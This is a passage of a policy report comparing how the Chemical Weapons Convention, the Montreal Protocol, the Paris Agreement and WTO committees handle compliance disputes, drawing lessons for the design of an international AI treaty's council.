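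Quieter methods may also often work. Trapp and Tang report that parties question each other bilaterally, but these exchanges are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how many suspicions they have settled.

The lesson for an AI treaty seems to be that governments will hesitate to use any inspection that amounts to an accusation. Negotiators could avoid this problem by letting each party request a fixed number of short-notice visits to large data centres each year. These visits would be routine, and the requesting government would not have to say whether it suspected anything.

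### The clause on good offices

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV* describes almost exactly the job of a council that helps settle disputes without binding authority. Parties that disagree about the convention's meaning or application must consult each other. The Council may help "by whatever means it deems appropriate", which includes offering its good offices, urging the disputants to start a procedure of their choice and recommending a time limit for it. The disputants can go to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The Council and the Conference can each ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* says its draft AI treaty borrows from Article XIV.

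There seems to be no public record of anyone using Article XIV. In 2018, the Conference gave the Secretariat the job of identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, and some governments argued that this amounted to amending the convention. They could have challenged the decision under Article XIV, but three years later Trapp and Tang still treated such a challenge as hypothetical.

The article's narrow scope partly explains this. It leaves accusations of non-compliance to Articles IX and XII. Trapp reads this as a safeguard against governments using a "dispute" to escape the compliance procedure. The parties have handled disagreements about the convention's meaning informally. The commission that prepared for the convention's entry into force left more than 60 issues unsettled, including which former weapons-development sites a government had to declare. Facilitators tried to bring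 delegations to agreement, but governments followed their own interpretations in the meantime, and Trapp found the work still unfinished in 2019. A recommended time limit, which Article XIV allows, might have helped.

### Powers beyond facilitation

The Executive Council normally decides by a two-thirds majority of all its members, so no government has a veto. The convention is vague about who determines whether a party has complied, but Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council can. The Council can ask the party to correct the problem by a set date, recommend penalties to the Conference, and take a grave case directly to the UN General Assembly or Security Council.

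Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend some of a party's rights. If the party's conduct could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures to the other parties. It tries to reach consensus first and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present. Neither the Conference nor the Executive Council can authorise force.

For many years the parties used these powers gently. When it became clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, delegates spent more than a year negotiating a response. Under the Conference's decision of December 2011, the two governments had to finish as early as possible, set themselves a timeline, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. The decision mentions compliance only twice, both times in the preamble.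 Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both wanted to comply but had run out of time, which is probably why the approach worked.

### Salisbury

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The agent later killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. The British government told the Executive Council that Russia had either carried out the attack or lost control of the agent, and that either way it had failed to declare part of its chemical weapons programme. Russia denied this.

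According to Trapp, Britain demanded an explanation from Russia without using any of the steps in Article IX. It also opened a criminal investigation and asked the Secretariat for technical assistance. The OPCW's experts confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had made or used it. In April the Council voted down a Russian proposal for a joint inquiry, which would have given the main suspect a part in the investigation, but the rejection allowed Russia to say that it had offered to cooperate.

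The technical finding had some effect even though Russia never accepted the accusation. In June the Conference condemned the use of a nerve agent in Salisbury, citing the Secretariat's report, and in 2019 the parties added several groups of toxic chemicals to the convention's most tightly controlled list. But Trapp and Tang point out that the OPCW never formally found Russia in breach. Britain also never made a formal complaint about the undeclared programme it alleged, so Russia did not have to answer the claim under the convention's rules.

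### The questions about Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in August 2020. Laboratories working for the OPCW identified the poison. That October, Russia asked the Secretariat for technical assistance. Russia says it wanted to work with OPCW experts to analyse the samples that Russian doctors had taken in Omsk, and to compare the results (Russia, 2022).

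A year later, 45 governments used Article IX's bilateral step to send Russia four questions about what it had done to investigate a chemical attack on its own territory (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia responded two days later. According to Meier and Kelle (2021), it submitted 235 pages of correspondence, news articles and questions that a far-right German party had asked in parliament. It also sent its own questions to several of the governments that had accused it.

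Those governments answered, and Germany said Russia already had all the information it needed to open an investigation, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Russia then circulated a written assessment of the answers. In December the United Kingdom (2021) told the Conference that Russia had made "no attempt to answer the four questions".

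Russia had met the deadline, and the bilateral step gives no one the authority to decide whether a reply is good enough. The 45 governments could then have asked the Council for a group of experts to review the 235 pages. They apparently did not, since Trapp and Tang wrote at the end of 2021 that no party had ever requested clarification through the Council. *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021), a commentary in The Hill, called the process an "academic exercise" that would not hold Moscow accountable. That is harsh but largely fair, though the questions did at least put Russia's refusal to explain itself on record, and by December 55 governments had joined a statement about the case.

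The Council procedure now seems to have been used for the first time. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, had killed him, and wrote to the Director-General. The letter did not look like a formal Article IX request, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. But by the Council's session in March, Russia had received questions under the paragraph that covers requests through the Council, and the United Kingdom (2026) was pressing Russia for a comprehensive response.

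Russia called the charge "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, as Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* reported. This argument is weak because the convention covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not it is on the control lists. The Director-General confirmed that it covers epibatidine. An AI treaty's technical staff could do the same when an accused government claims that a disputed training run falls outside the rules. Their view would not settle the accusation, but it would make that excuse harder to defend.

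### Syria: from fact-finding to a lost vote

Syria joined the convention in autumn 2013 to avoid American-led air strikes, after a sarin attack killed civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. Within about a year, a joint mission of the OPCW and the UN had removed Syria's declared stockpile. By then there were reports of new chemical attacks, and several governments suspected that the declaration was incomplete.

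No party asked for clarification through the Council or for a challenge inspection. Instead, the Director-General negotiated the creation of two new bodies with the Syrian government, and the Council endorsed them. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in Syria's declaration. This got investigators into the country quickly, but the convention's parties had never negotiated the bodies' terms of reference among themselves. Trapp argues that the bodies therefore depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and were open to charges of bias.

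The assessment team's consultations led Syria to declare another production facility and three research sites during 2014. Samples also cast doubt on some of Syria's explanations, including one that might have stood if the two sides had only talked. Syria said it had never finished an underground plant for filling munitions with sarin, but inspectors found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil there. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) reports that officials then offered several explanations, none of which the inspectors found scientifically plausible.

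The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to say who was responsible for an attack. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation with that mandate, and its investigators blamed some attacks on the Syrian armed forces and others on the Islamic State group. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the investigation's extension. That month, the Executive Council in The Hague considered two opposing drafts, one questioning the investigation and the other condemning Syria, and agreed on neither.

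Britain and its allies then called a special session of the Conference, where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Some of the 24 were protecting Syria. Others, such as Cuba, thought that a technical organisation should not assign blame.

The new investigators reported in April 2020 reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party to the convention of using them, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In July the Executive Council gave Syria a list of measures to take and a deadline. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had made no progress on any of them, according to the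 Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

No member had lost these rights before, but the loss was largely symbolic, and Syria's conduct did not improve. Later that year Syria refused a visa to a member of an inspection team. It also told the OPCW that two chlorine cylinders, evidence from an attack on the town of Douma, had been destroyed in a strike on a Syrian facility. In November 2023 the Conference went further and called for restrictions on chemical transfers to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

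The Secretariat's findings had much more effect on other governments than on Syria. Years of consultations had not produced a majority for penalties, and the Conference could hardly have suspended a member on its accusers' word alone. Russia and Iran rejected the findings, but they were still useful because the Council and the Conference could act without consensus. In a council that needed every member's agreement, the same report would probably have led to another deadlock.

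### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. Qatar became the new government's main advocate at the OPCW. In July 2025, Qatar requested a meeting of the Executive Council on Syria's behalf, because events in the country had disrupted the inspectors' work. The Council met six days later, according to the OPCW (2025). In October it adopted a Qatari proposal for destroying any remaining weapons quickly on site.

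Under the terms of the 2021 suspension, Syria could regain its rights only after completing every measure on the Council's list. The new government was cooperating but was far from finished. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council decide whether to restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. According to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), Syria's progress by then included amending its declaration and taking the first steps towards destroying what it had found. In *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits a series of Qatari consultations for the broad support. Qatar has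 an interest in saying so, but 66 other parties did co-sponsor its draft.

Physical evidence has since confirmed that the old declaration was false. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November, Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under the Secretariat's supervision, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), a report for the state news agency.

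The change of government brought the cooperation that the findings and the suspension had not. The new authorities could build on the inspectors' earlier work, because the OPCW still had a list of unanswered questions and suspected sites. It has also asked Syria for copies of any archives found there. An AI treaty's staff should keep similar files on disputes that the council cannot settle, because a later government may be willing to answer the remaining questions. The council should also be able to restore a member's rights in stages, so that a government gets something in return before the work is finished.

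## The Montreal Protocol: recommendations tied to money and trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every country has joined it. Its compliance committee has no inspectors like those in The Hague and can only make recommendations. Governments have still had reason to listen, because member countries can tie aid and trade rights to the committee's advice.

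### Ten governments and an "amicable solution"

The treaty's council, the Meeting of the Parties, elects ten parties from across the world's regions to two-year terms on an Implementation Committee. The committee normally meets twice a year. It held its 76th meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, according to Seychelles Nation's *Montreal Protocol meetings in Thailand* (2026).

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) allows a case to begin in three ways. A government that doubts another's compliance can write to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a possible breach it notices while preparing its report on the parties' data. A government can also report itself if it concludes that it cannot fully comply despite its best efforts.

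When one government complains about another, the secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the accused government normally has three months to reply. The case goes to the committee within six months, even if the accused government has not replied. This timetable suits chemicals that do damage over decades, but it would be far too slow for a disputed AI training run.

The committee looks for the facts and likely causes, and seeks an "amicable solution" that respects the Protocol. It may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The accused government can join the discussion, but neither it nor the complainant may help write or adopt the recommendations. This rule matters in practice because the 1995 meeting that adopted a decision on Ukraine's compliance also elected Ukraine to the committee.

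The Meeting of the Parties then decides what to do. It can provide assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of a government's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to financial support (Werksman, *Compliance and Transition*, 1996). The parties can also still use the ordinary procedure for settling disputes.

### Five governments announce a problem

Industrialised parties had to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 January 1996, apart from small exemptions. In May 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine told the other parties that they might not meet their obligations. Russia was the most important of the five, as it accounted for over 60 per cent of the region's consumption of these chemicals and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries.

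Russia had not formally reported itself, but the committee treated the joint statement as a self-report, and Russia attended its meetings and answered questions. No other government therefore had to accuse Russia. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have been very reluctant to make such accusations.

Russia asked for up to five more years to comply, no new limits on its exports, and money. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from an obligation. The first argument was weak because Russia itself had ratified the treaty's London Amendment in January 1992. Werksman thinks Russia made these arguments mainly to win sympathy.

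Russia had a better case on fairness. By some calculations Russians were poorer than Brazilians, but Brazil could draw on the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, while Russia was supposed to pay into it. Russia was already more than $54 million behind on its contributions.

The committee replied that nothing in the Protocol let it extend one party's deadline. It tried to agree on recommendations with the Russian delegation just before the Meeting of the Parties in Vienna that December, but the two sides differed over monitoring and trade. The recommendations went to the meeting without Russia's full agreement.

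### Consensus minus one

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could export the controlled chemicals to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it made sure that those countries did not resell them. The decision implied but did not state a ban on sales to other industrialised countries, and it did not mention sales to developing countries. The parties also recommended international aid for Russia, but Russia would have to settle any questions about its reports or conduct with the committee before the money was paid.

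Ukraine accepted a similar bargain and agreed to limit its exports, but Russia did not. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, Russia's delegate called the terms "discriminatory measures and sanctions" against a state that had so far met its obligations. He pointed out that the list of measures began with assistance, followed by cautions, and complained that the parties had gone straight to the harshest option. He proposed other wording and asked for a vote.

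The secretariat explained that, by the parties' established practice, a decision could pass by consensus despite a single party's objection, which the meeting's report would record. The parties adopted the decision on that basis, without the vote Russia had requested. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and found only one earlier example, when the parties overrode a technical reservation from Japan.

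The rule is worth copying, although it stretches the meaning of "consensus". An AI treaty's council that had to work by consensus could agree at its first meeting that an accused government cannot block advice about itself. The rule would fail if the accused had even one ally willing to block the advice on its behalf, and it would be useless in a council with two members.

Russia also had some reason to complain about the timing. The parties were limiting its trade because they expected a breach, but its deadline was still more than three weeks away, and they noted in the decision that Russia had complied in 1995.

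### Aid in instalments

Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund set up by governments, two UN agencies and the World Bank. The GEF required the committee's endorsement before it paid for ozone projects in a country under the non-compliance procedure.

The GEF divided Russia's aid into three instalments. The first, an $8.6 million grant to replace CFCs as propellants, was meant to remove about a tenth of Russia's 1992 CFC consumption. The GEF approved the second on condition that Russia satisfactorily answered the committee's questions. Russia could still have refused to answer, but it would have lost the money.

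Russia objected fiercely to the trade terms in December 1995. From July 1996, however, it limited its exports to developing countries and the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*. At the end of 1996 the parties confirmed that Russia was in breach and kept its aid conditional, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*. They also noted its "considerable progress".

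The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, from 1998, reports that Russia's CFC consumption fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Russia promised to cut it to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to end both production and consumption by 1 June 2000. These tonnages are weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. A special programme to close the factories, signed in October 1998, supported Russia's promises. The parties agreed to treat Russia as a member in good standing while it kept to the plan, but warned that they would consider stopping its trade in CFCs if it did not.

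Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. It stopped importing and exporting the chemicals in March 2000 and shut down CFC production on 20 December, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*. The parties noted the missed targets, welcomed the shutdown and recommended more help, but did not carry out their threat.

Russia therefore stopped making CFCs almost exactly five years late, which was the longest extension it had asked for. The parties had refused to grant that extension in law, but they tolerated the delay in practice. In return they got annual reports, limits on exports and some control over how Russia spent the aid. They also avoided setting a precedent that other governments could have used to demand new deadlines.

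The case took at least five decisions over six years. Cases about lesser breaches can end much faster. Russia broke the rules again in 2009 by exporting 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs, to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. The parties decided that no further action was necessary because Russia had already tightened its controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*.

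### A banned gas in the air

The committee usually relies on reports from governments, which are of little use if a government does not know about a breach or conceals it. In May 2018 American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling too slowly. Countries had reported almost no production of the gas since 2006, and the worldwide phase-out was due to be complete by 2010. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts average emissions in 2014–2016 about 13,000 tonnes a year above their 2002–2012 level. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres pointed to a source in the north.

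To find the source, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). They combined the readings with weather data in computer models to work out where the polluted air had come from (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest remains unexplained, partly because few stations cover other parts of Asia, Africa or South America.

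Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), the agency concluded that makers of insulating foam were using CFC-11 again because China's phase-out of an HCFC had raised the price of the legal alternative. The agency's report accused 18 companies.

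China was defensive at first. At a working group of the parties in July 2018, its delegation praised the *Nature* article but condemned the campaigners' "baseless accusations". It said that nine of the 19 firms it had looked into showed no sign of CFC-11, nine were still under investigation and one was awaiting test results. But at the Meeting of the Parties that November, China reported on a national inspection campaign and admitted that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

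China gives its own account of its enforcement in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. They shut down three hidden CFC-11 workshops in 2018 and 2019, one behind a seafood processor. They also stationed supervisors at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. That was probably the most useful measure, since 16 chemical plants are much easier to watch than thousands of small foam makers.

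Inspectors seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the workshops, far too little to explain the thousands of extra tonnes a year implied by the air measurements. One foam company alone had bought and used 849.5 tonnes, according to Cooling Post. Presumably, most of the illegal producers had closed before the inspectors arrived or were never caught.

Emissions nevertheless fell quickly. In 2019 the world emitted about 18,000 tonnes less CFC-11 than in 2018, a drop of roughly a quarter that brought emissions back to their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for a large part of the fall. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years.

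China's crackdown may not explain all of the decline in production. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, date the decline to 2017–2018, so it may have begun before the *Nature* article appeared. They suggest only that the timely reporting and the response by Chinese industry and government "perhaps" prevented a serious delay.

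### The case that went around the committee

The parties seem to have dealt with CFC-11 almost entirely outside the non-compliance procedure. They discussed it in the working group and the full meeting, asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and urged every party to keep to the phase-out. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists CFC-11 and the Implementation Committee's work as separate items at the 2018 meeting. Yang concludes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty".

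None of the three ways to open a case fitted well. No government wanted to be the formal accuser, China would not declare itself unable to comply, and the secretariat had no discrepancy in the official data to follow up. The committee's rules also let it consider other compliance information that the secretariat forwards, which could have included the air measurements. But a formal case would have given China a reason to contest every figure, while the informal talks let it move from denial to cooperation within four months.

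Money still played a part. China had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and Japan warned in July 2018 that it might struggle to keep supporting the Fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. China later sent the Fund's executive committee a progress report in response to a committee decision. The committee thus obtained a formal account without anyone opening a compliance case.

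The parties had depended on outsiders to discover the breach, and the informal approach did not correct this weakness. A similar gap has since appeared between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged governments to share air measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

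Outsiders would find it harder to detect violations of an AI treaty. Anyone with a station downwind can measure CFC-11 without China's permission, but a training run releases nothing that identifies it. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and perhaps how much heat it gives off, but not what its chips are computing. The example of carbon tetrachloride is more useful, since advanced chips are also an input handled by relatively few companies.

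### Cheap substitutes, aid or the committee

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that countries obeyed the Protocol because industry had affordable substitutes and donors paid for the change, and that the committee contributed little. Russia admitted that it had met its targets before 1996 only because its economy had collapsed. In 1996 it produced 16,770 tonnes of CFCs when its own plan allowed 28,000, so the slump apparently still accounted for much of the reduction. The CFC-11 episode also supports this view, because foam makers went back to a banned chemical when the legal one became expensive.

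Compliance and aid still go together. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets for reducing hydrofluorocarbons, a newer group of refrigerants, and the Multilateral Fund has approved $174.5 million for national plans in 91 countries. In Kigali the parties agreed on a $695 million Fund budget for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money.

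But the sceptic's account fits Russia less well than it first appears. Russian factories could not make the substitutes, and importing them would have been expensive, so Russia had a commercial reason to keep producing CFCs. Donors could have paid for new equipment while the old factories kept running. The committee's questions let donors check progress before releasing the next instalment, and Werksman argues that this made Russia more accountable than its own assurances could have. The export limits are harder still to attribute to cheap substitutes or the slump, since Russia adopted them after the parties' decision and against its commercial interest.

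The committee therefore seems to have made the aid more effective, but without the aid it would probably have achieved little. Trade restrictions mattered less than the parties' stern language suggests. Werksman expected the GEF's money to matter more than the vague export limits, and the parties never used the tougher measures they threatened in 1998.

In an AI treaty, the same combination of money and trade would work best for governments that want to comply but cannot. A council could link its recommendations to funding for engineers and monitoring equipment, and perhaps to continued access to imported chips. It would have much less to offer a government that broke a training cap to get ahead of a rival, because a smaller model is a poor substitute for the one that government wants. The United States and China would also be hard to influence with aid, and each makes or designs AI chips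 of its own.

### The Paris Agreement's committee

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a compliance committee without any of these levers. Article 15 requires the committee to work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Its 12 experts serve in a personal capacity. Under rules that governments adopted in 2018, the committee automatically takes up a case when a government fails to submit its national climate plan or certain mandatory reports. A government can also refer its own case to the committee, but not another government's.

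The committee cannot say whether a climate plan is ambitious enough or whether a country has achieved it. If a government's reports contain serious and persistent inconsistencies, the committee needs that government's consent to look into them. It can talk to the government, recommend an action plan, help it approach sources of finance and issue findings of fact about missing documents. It cannot hold up funding or restrict trade, so a government that ignores its advice risks little beyond embarrassment.

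Starting cases automatically is nevertheless a good idea for an AI treaty. If a government had to report its large data centres every year, a missing report could open a case without anyone making an accusation. The council would then ask the government for the report, which is much easier to supply than an admission that it broke the treaty.

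## World Trade Organization committees: raising concerns before they become lawsuits

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can question one another's rules while those rules are still drafts, before anyone has broken an obligation. They mostly do this in two committees, both open to every member. One deals with technical barriers to trade (TBT), which are product requirements such as labelling, testing and safety standards. The other deals with sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures, which protect food safety and the health of animals and plants. A complaint in either committee is called a specific trade concern. The committees can discuss it but cannot rule on it, so a member that wants a ruling has to start a lawsuit.

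### From a draft rule to a question in Geneva

Under the TBT Agreement, a government must notify other members of a planned product rule early enough for them to comment if the rule could significantly affect their trade and does not follow an international standard. Each government also runs an "enquiry point", an office that answers other members' questions, and many problems probably end there. The EU, the only member that publishes such figures, sent 818 comments to other members' enquiry points between 2005 and 2014 but raised only 161 concerns in the two committees (Wolfe 2020, *Reforming WTO Conflict Management*).

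Wolfe follows one case through the steps. In December 2018 the EU gave notice that it would not renew its approval of chlorothalonil, a fungicide. Six members commented through the EU's enquiry point in February. At the TBT Committee's meeting in March, three delegations submitted written questions and seven asked questions aloud. The EU later supplied written answers, and members raised the subject again at the next two meetings. The minutes record the exchange, but when Wolfe wrote, there was no sign whether the answers had satisfied anyone.

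Other members can support a concern, and the record names them, so the accused government can see how many trading partners object. WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists three countries that complained about Ireland's draft alcohol regulations that June, and nine more that supported them. China's complaint about an EU cybersecurity proposal is on the same list and had no supporters.

Much of the bargaining takes place outside committee meetings. Members of the SPS Committee usually agree to exchange information and hold bilateral talks about a concern, according to the WTO (2016). Wolfe notes that putting a concern on the agenda can itself prompt a settlement before the meeting. Since 2014 the SPS Committee has also had a procedure for talks under a facilitator, with deadlines and a final report. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, considers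 this procedure more structured and transparent than the usual discussions. An AI treaty's council could adopt the procedure almost unchanged.

### Counting settlements

According to *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), members had raised 886 concerns in the TBT Committee by late 2025 and had reported only 12 as resolved and 13 as partly resolved, or about 3 per cent together. In the SPS Committee they had reported 271 as resolved and 76 as partly resolved, or 56 per cent together, while 272 had no recorded status. The two committees work in much the same way, so most of the gap must come from reporting habits.

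The SPS Committee's workload is still growing. It took up 79 concerns at its June 2026 meeting, up from 71 the previous November, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026).

Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström (*In the Shadow of the DSU*, 2013) found that the overwhelming majority of concerns raised in the two committees never became formal disputes, and they thought the committees' work significantly helped to defuse conflicts. By Lachmann's count, 57 disputes have involved the TBT Agreement, and 11 produced findings under it. Members also raised all 11 matters in the TBT committee, though one only after the lawsuit had begun.

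It is hard to know how much of this is success. Horn and his co-authors treated a concern as resolved if nobody had raised it for two years and no lawsuit had followed, but admitted the cut-off was arbitrary. In March 2025 China revived a concern about India's testing rules for telecoms equipment that had been dormant since 2021. The US complaint about EU radio equipment rules would now count as resolved under the two-year test, even though the United States ended it in November 2022 by protesting that the EU had ignored its comments.

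Members also have reasons to keep real settlements quiet. Wolfe suggests that a deal may discriminate against other countries or include a favour on an unrelated issue. A large exporter that has found a way around a barrier may not want its competitors to know how.

Asking members directly seems to help. In July 2025 the Council for Trade in Goods, the TBT Committee's parent body, decided that members should report when a concern raised there had been settled. By November they had reported 28 concerns as resolved and 69 as partly resolved, together close to half the total. In nine of these cases, the accused government had not confirmed the report.

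Of 220 concerns raised in the same council, 52 became disputes, a far higher share than in the technical committees. The small number of lawsuits over technical complaints is limited evidence that the committees prevent them, because many of those complaints were probably never worth the cost of suing, with or without a committee. An AI treaty's council should ask both sides for the outcome after a fixed period and record silence as "unknown".

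### Rules that changed and a law that did not

China's planned rules on information technology in its insurance industry raised concerns about where companies would have to store data and whether they could send it abroad. In 2016 and 2017 China told the TBT Committee that these questions went beyond the TBT Agreement and that it had notified the rules only "to show good will". Other members kept the concern on the agenda anyway. In February 2020 China announced that it had abandoned the rules.

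China's decision to drop the rules is about as clear an outcome as the records offer, but the WTO's database does not list the concern as resolved, and China may also have had domestic reasons. The committee contributed by making China defend the rules in front of other governments for more than three years.

Raising concerns may more typically lead to partial change. Members raised concerns about India's security rules for telecoms equipment 30 times between 2010 and 2020. India first argued that the TBT Agreement did not apply because the rules protected national security. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of product rules, and that such rules must still restrict trade no more than necessary. India repeatedly postponed parts of the rules, and Lachmann thinks the complaints may have contributed to the delays. By the last discussion,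 in May 2020, the EU and Canada were mainly asking about specific details.

China's Cybersecurity Law shows how little the procedure can achieve when a government is determined to keep a measure. Members raised the law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, and China's Encryption Law 27 times. The United States, the EU and Japan led the complaints. At the June 2018 meeting, China and the other delegations discussing three of its cybersecurity measures mostly referred to their previous statements. Lachmann found no sign that China was willing to adapt these measures.

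Some food safety concerns also come up repeatedly. The longest-running, about import restrictions over mad cow disease, had been raised 53 times since June 2004, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025).

Governments have reasons to keep raising a concern. Doing so costs much less than a lawsuit, shows companies at home that their government is doing something, and prevents the accused government from treating silence as acceptance.

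In *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, Holzer (2018) found that most concerns about technical barriers to trade (TBT) disappear from the agenda without becoming disputes. But according to Wolfe's summary of her findings, the procedure fails when the issue is inherently political, either at home or between the two governments. Lachmann sees the same problem with rules, including the EU's AI Act, that a government has spent years preparing and regards as a matter of security or prestige.

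### China's questions about the EU AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021. China raised a concern the following March, with eight points. Among other things, it asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to remove market regulators' power to see a system's source code.

The EU answered that the definition had to be technology-neutral to cover future products and drew on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Regulators would see source code only if they needed it to check a high-risk system and made a reasoned request. From November 2022 China turned to the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU replied that the fines were modelled on existing laws, such as its data protection regulation.

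China eventually stopped asking the EU for a new definition, although the EU had not provided one, and the definition in the final law is still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its law but adopted little of what China suggested. Azevedo found the discussion superficial and noted that no one proposed technical solutions.

The EU's answers still gave China and every other exporter an official account of when European regulators may demand source code. If a regulator later asked for source code without giving reasons, an exporter could quote that account.

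Complaints against China have centred on cybersecurity and encryption. Lachmann counted 47 TBT concerns about software and other digital features of products by mid-2025, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. None had led to a lawsuit. Members have also raised such complaints in other WTO bodies. According to Third World Network, China complained in the Council for Trade in Services in June 2026 about the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act. China objected to the inclusion of "non-technical risks", which it said were aimed at 18 sectors.

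All these arguments are about rules that anyone can read. An AI treaty's council could use the same method when a government drafts a regulation on how its developers must count training compute. Other parties could point out a loophole before anyone trained a model under the regulation. But no government would give notice of a secret training run, and written questions alone could not establish how large the run was.

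### With and without the threat of a lawsuit

Unlike the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the TBT and SPS committees cannot judge disputes, but a member that fails to resolve a complaint there can take it to a WTO panel. According to tralac's *The WTO Dispute Settlement Impasse*, members had brought 621 disputes since 1995. Wolfe thinks questions in a committee can help trade officials persuade colleagues at home to change a rule, because a lawsuit might follow. He adds that the prospect of embarrassing questions might persuade them just as well.

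Until 2019, the losing side in a WTO dispute could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of judges. The United States blocked new appointments. According to Japan's trade ministry, METI, it argued, among other things, that the judges ignored their 90-day deadline and treated their own reports as precedent. On 11 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and the body stopped working. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the case unfinished by appealing to a body that cannot hear it, which is known as an "appeal into the void".

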